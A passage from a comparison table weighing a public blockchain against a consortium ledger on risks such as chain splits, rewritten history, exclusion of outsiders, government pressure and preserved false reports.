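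| Split | Users and exchanges choose a branch | An accidental split is unlikely, but members who leave can copy the ledger | Consortium, slightly |
| Rewritten history | Outsiders have copies and would notice | Members can hide a change unless outsiders have a signed fingerprint | Public chain |
| Exclusion of outsiders | Anyone who can pay can vote | Existing members decide who joins | Public chain, though it favours the rich |
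| Government pressure | Anonymous operators are hard to reach, but exchanges and known signers obey | Every member has to obey its own government | Depends on whether the order is justified |
| False reports | The ledger preserves them | The ledger preserves them, though evaluators with a seat may catch some | Consortium, if it includes evaluators |
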